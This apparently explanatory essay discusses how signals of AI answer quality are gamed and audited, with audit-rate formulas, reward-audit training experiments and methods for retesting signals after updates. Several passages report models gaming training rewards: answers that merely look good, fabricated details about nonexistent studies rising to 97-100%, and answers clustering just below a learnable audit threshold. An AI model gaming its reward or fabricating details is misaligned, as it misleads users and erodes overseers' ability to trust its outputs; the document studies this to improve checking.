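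This remedy works only if the senders respond to this decision-maker and the decision-maker sticks to the low weight even though the data, at 0.74, seem to justify a higher one. A developer who decides how much a training reward favors citations can meet both conditions, but a single chatbot user can't meet the first, because the model won't cite differently when one person trusts it less. That user should give a citation whatever weight current data support, which may be much less than its past accuracy suggests if developers have since rewarded citations in training.

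In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik add that when the stakes are higher, a measure reveals more about people's ability to game it and less about how they would act if they weren't gaming it. Showing the measure to more observers can also make it less informative for those who already had it. So a signal that works well for a few careful readers may stop working once everyone relies on it.

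### What economists expect AI to do to signals

Economic work from 2026 suggests several ways readers might respond, including asking for evidence that costs more than text. In the pitch-writing experiment in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, evaluators asked for about 6% to 9% more of this evidence, such as background investigations, when writers could use ChatGPT.

Fourie (2026) argues in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that when AI makes fluent prose easy to produce, the correlation between good prose and good research falls towards zero but does not become negative. Polished prose would become a warning sign only if authors with weak evidence used AI more than others. He recommends that journals scrutinise the claims and evidence instead of the prose.

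Demanding harder evidence can have side effects. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can show ability through a document that AI helps write or through a supervised work trial, where AI doesn't help. AI makes imitation easier, so strong applicants have to produce more to stand out. This extra work can exceed the effort AI saves, even if employers still judge every applicant's ability correctly.

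Companies that sell AI also respond to checking. In one of Vaccari's examples, employers have to make room for longer work trials, which they would not do voluntarily. Strong applicants then need less help with their documents, so the AI provider earns more by serving weak applicants, who can now match the strong ones. Employers end up knowing less. The example was built to show that checking can backfire, and it gives no reason to expect that checking usually does.

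### How often to audit

A supplier who fakes a signal, for instance by marking AI translations as "checked by an expert" when nobody checked them, responds to the chance of being caught. Let *G* be the gain from an undetected fake, *P* the penalty for a detected one and *c* the chance of detection. Faking earns (1 − *c*)*G* − *cP* on average. This is below zero, the extra profit from honesty, only if

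*c* > *G*/(*G* + *P*).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the chance of being caught must exceed 1/5, or 20%. The chance of being caught is the share of outputs audited multiplied by the share of fakes that an audit catches. If audits catch 80% of fakes, the buyer must audit more than 0.20/0.80, or a quarter, of the outputs.

| Penalty, if the gain is 1 | Chance of being caught must exceed | Audit more than, if checks catch 80% | Audit more than, if checks catch 30% |
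|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | No share is enough |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |

Bańka and Chudziak's *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an AI system that proposes actions, but also counts the effort saved by faking. If skipping the expert saves the translator another 0.5, the chance of being caught must exceed 1.5/5, or 30%, so the buyer must audit more than 37.5% of the documents.

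Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a fault that persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 data controls and detects 80% of the faults in them. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a 69% chance.

Raising the penalty is less dependable than the formula suggests, because auditors also respond to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties". A bigger penalty makes faking less attractive, so auditors find less to catch and check less often, and faking becomes worthwhile again. In the standard model, the rate of honesty depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. A buyer can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it even after a run of clean results.

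### Audits inside a training reward

A training reward can work like an audit. The gain is the extra reward for an answer that merely looks good, and the penalty is a deduction when a more reliable check exposes it. Under the formula, rare audits with large penalties should deter as well as frequent audits with small ones if the expected penalty is the same.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. An automated rater supplied the ordinary reward. In randomly audited cases, a stronger pair of raters replaced its score and imposed a fine if the first score had been much too high. The fine rate fell as the audit rate rose, keeping their product constant.

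| Share audited | Fine rate | Final answers preferred to those before this training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, contrary to the formula. A person can change their behaviour after reading about a large fine, without having paid one, but a model in training changes only through the rewards its own answers receive. When audits are rare, a few heavily penalised answers therefore dominate the updates, and the rest teach the model nothing about faking.

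Auditing the most suspicious answers was about as effective per audit as auditing at random. But targeted audits have a threshold that a model can learn. Wang and colleagues found slightly more answers than expected just below that threshold, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance. The models in this experiment had only one to two billion parameters.

The formula also fails if the model has no honest alternative. A penalty can't deter a mistake that the model can't recognise, unless the reward lets it decline or state a low confidence. Audits after release deter the model only if the developer trains it on the results, but they can still deter the company or professional who supplies the answers.

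### Retesting a signal after an update

A model update can invisibly change what a signal means. Wang and colleagues trained two models with each of two automated raters that were equally accurate on test data, then asked the models about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Before this training, the models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. Training with the first rater raised these figures to 97% and 100%. Training with the second lowered them to 17% and 30%, but those models also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. A detailed answer is therefore much weaker evidence that its subject exists when it comes from a model trained with the first rater than from one trained with the second.

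To retest a signal, a reader labels a sample of the new version's answers as right or wrong and counts how often the signal appears in each group. Suppose the signal is that the model can quote a supporting passage when asked, and that the reader labels 200 answers from each version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the signal | 144 of 160 (90%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
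| Wrong answers with the signal | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Chance right if the signal is present | 95% | 93% |
| Chance right if the signal is absent | 33% | 53% |

The signal has lost most of its value, but someone who tracked only the accuracy of answers that have it would see a fall from 95% to 93% and probably ignore it. The new version's higher overall accuracy hides the decline. To detect it, the reader also has to label answers without the signal and count the wrong ones separately.

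The number of wrong answers limits the precision of the estimate. If 12 of 20 wrong answers have the signal, the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. That is enough to show a decline here, because the interval for the old version is 10% to 35%. Detecting a smaller change would take more wrong answers. Collecting 40 of them takes about 400 labels if the model is right 90% of the time, and 2,000 if it is right 98% of the time. Harder questions produce wrong answers faster, but both versions should then answer the same questions.

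Some checks should stay out of training. Wang and colleagues noted that their stronger raters were no longer neutral judges once their audit scores had been used in training, so they used other models to compare the final answers. A developer can reserve a set of questions and a checking method that never affect the reward. A user can keep a private set, avoid sending corrections to the provider as feedback, and add some new questions for each test in case the old ones have reached the training data. Running a small set every month also helps detect changes the provider did not announce.

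### Whether better models make checking unnecessary

One objection is that models keep improving, so this work will soon take more time than it saves. That view is already reasonable for some tasks, and Lijo (2026) calculates the break-even point in *Counting the Bandages*. If checking a draft takes five minutes on average, fixing an error takes ten, and dealing with a missed error takes 600, then checking saves time only when more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

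It is hard to know whether a model has reached this level. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A public benchmark score can't replace this check because it covers different tasks. A new version of the model may also need a new test.

Above the threshold in Lijo's model, a worker who knows the error rate and checks for the ideal length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is. A better AI shortens the checking but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. This result depends on assumptions about how checking works, and holds only roughly if the worker stops at the first error.

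Trusting a model too much undoes the benefit. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When he told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he told it the true rate.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so verifying very accurate output may take more effort rather than less. The paper adds that greater use can outweigh greater accuracy. If a review agency receives three times as many applications and better screening halves its error rate, it will approve 1.5 times as many harmful ones.

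*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising an AI agent whose work sometimes contained faults with no visible symptoms. People who missed such a fault were often highly confident, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this. Participants resolved 12 of 24 faults when the faulty task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people quickly become less watchful when the agent does good work.

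To measure how well reviewers catch errors, a team can have a colleague plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Reviewers who find only three in ten would have to audit two-thirds of the translations in the earlier example, instead of a quarter, to deter faking. The colleague should keep a list of the planted errors so that none of them reaches the final version.
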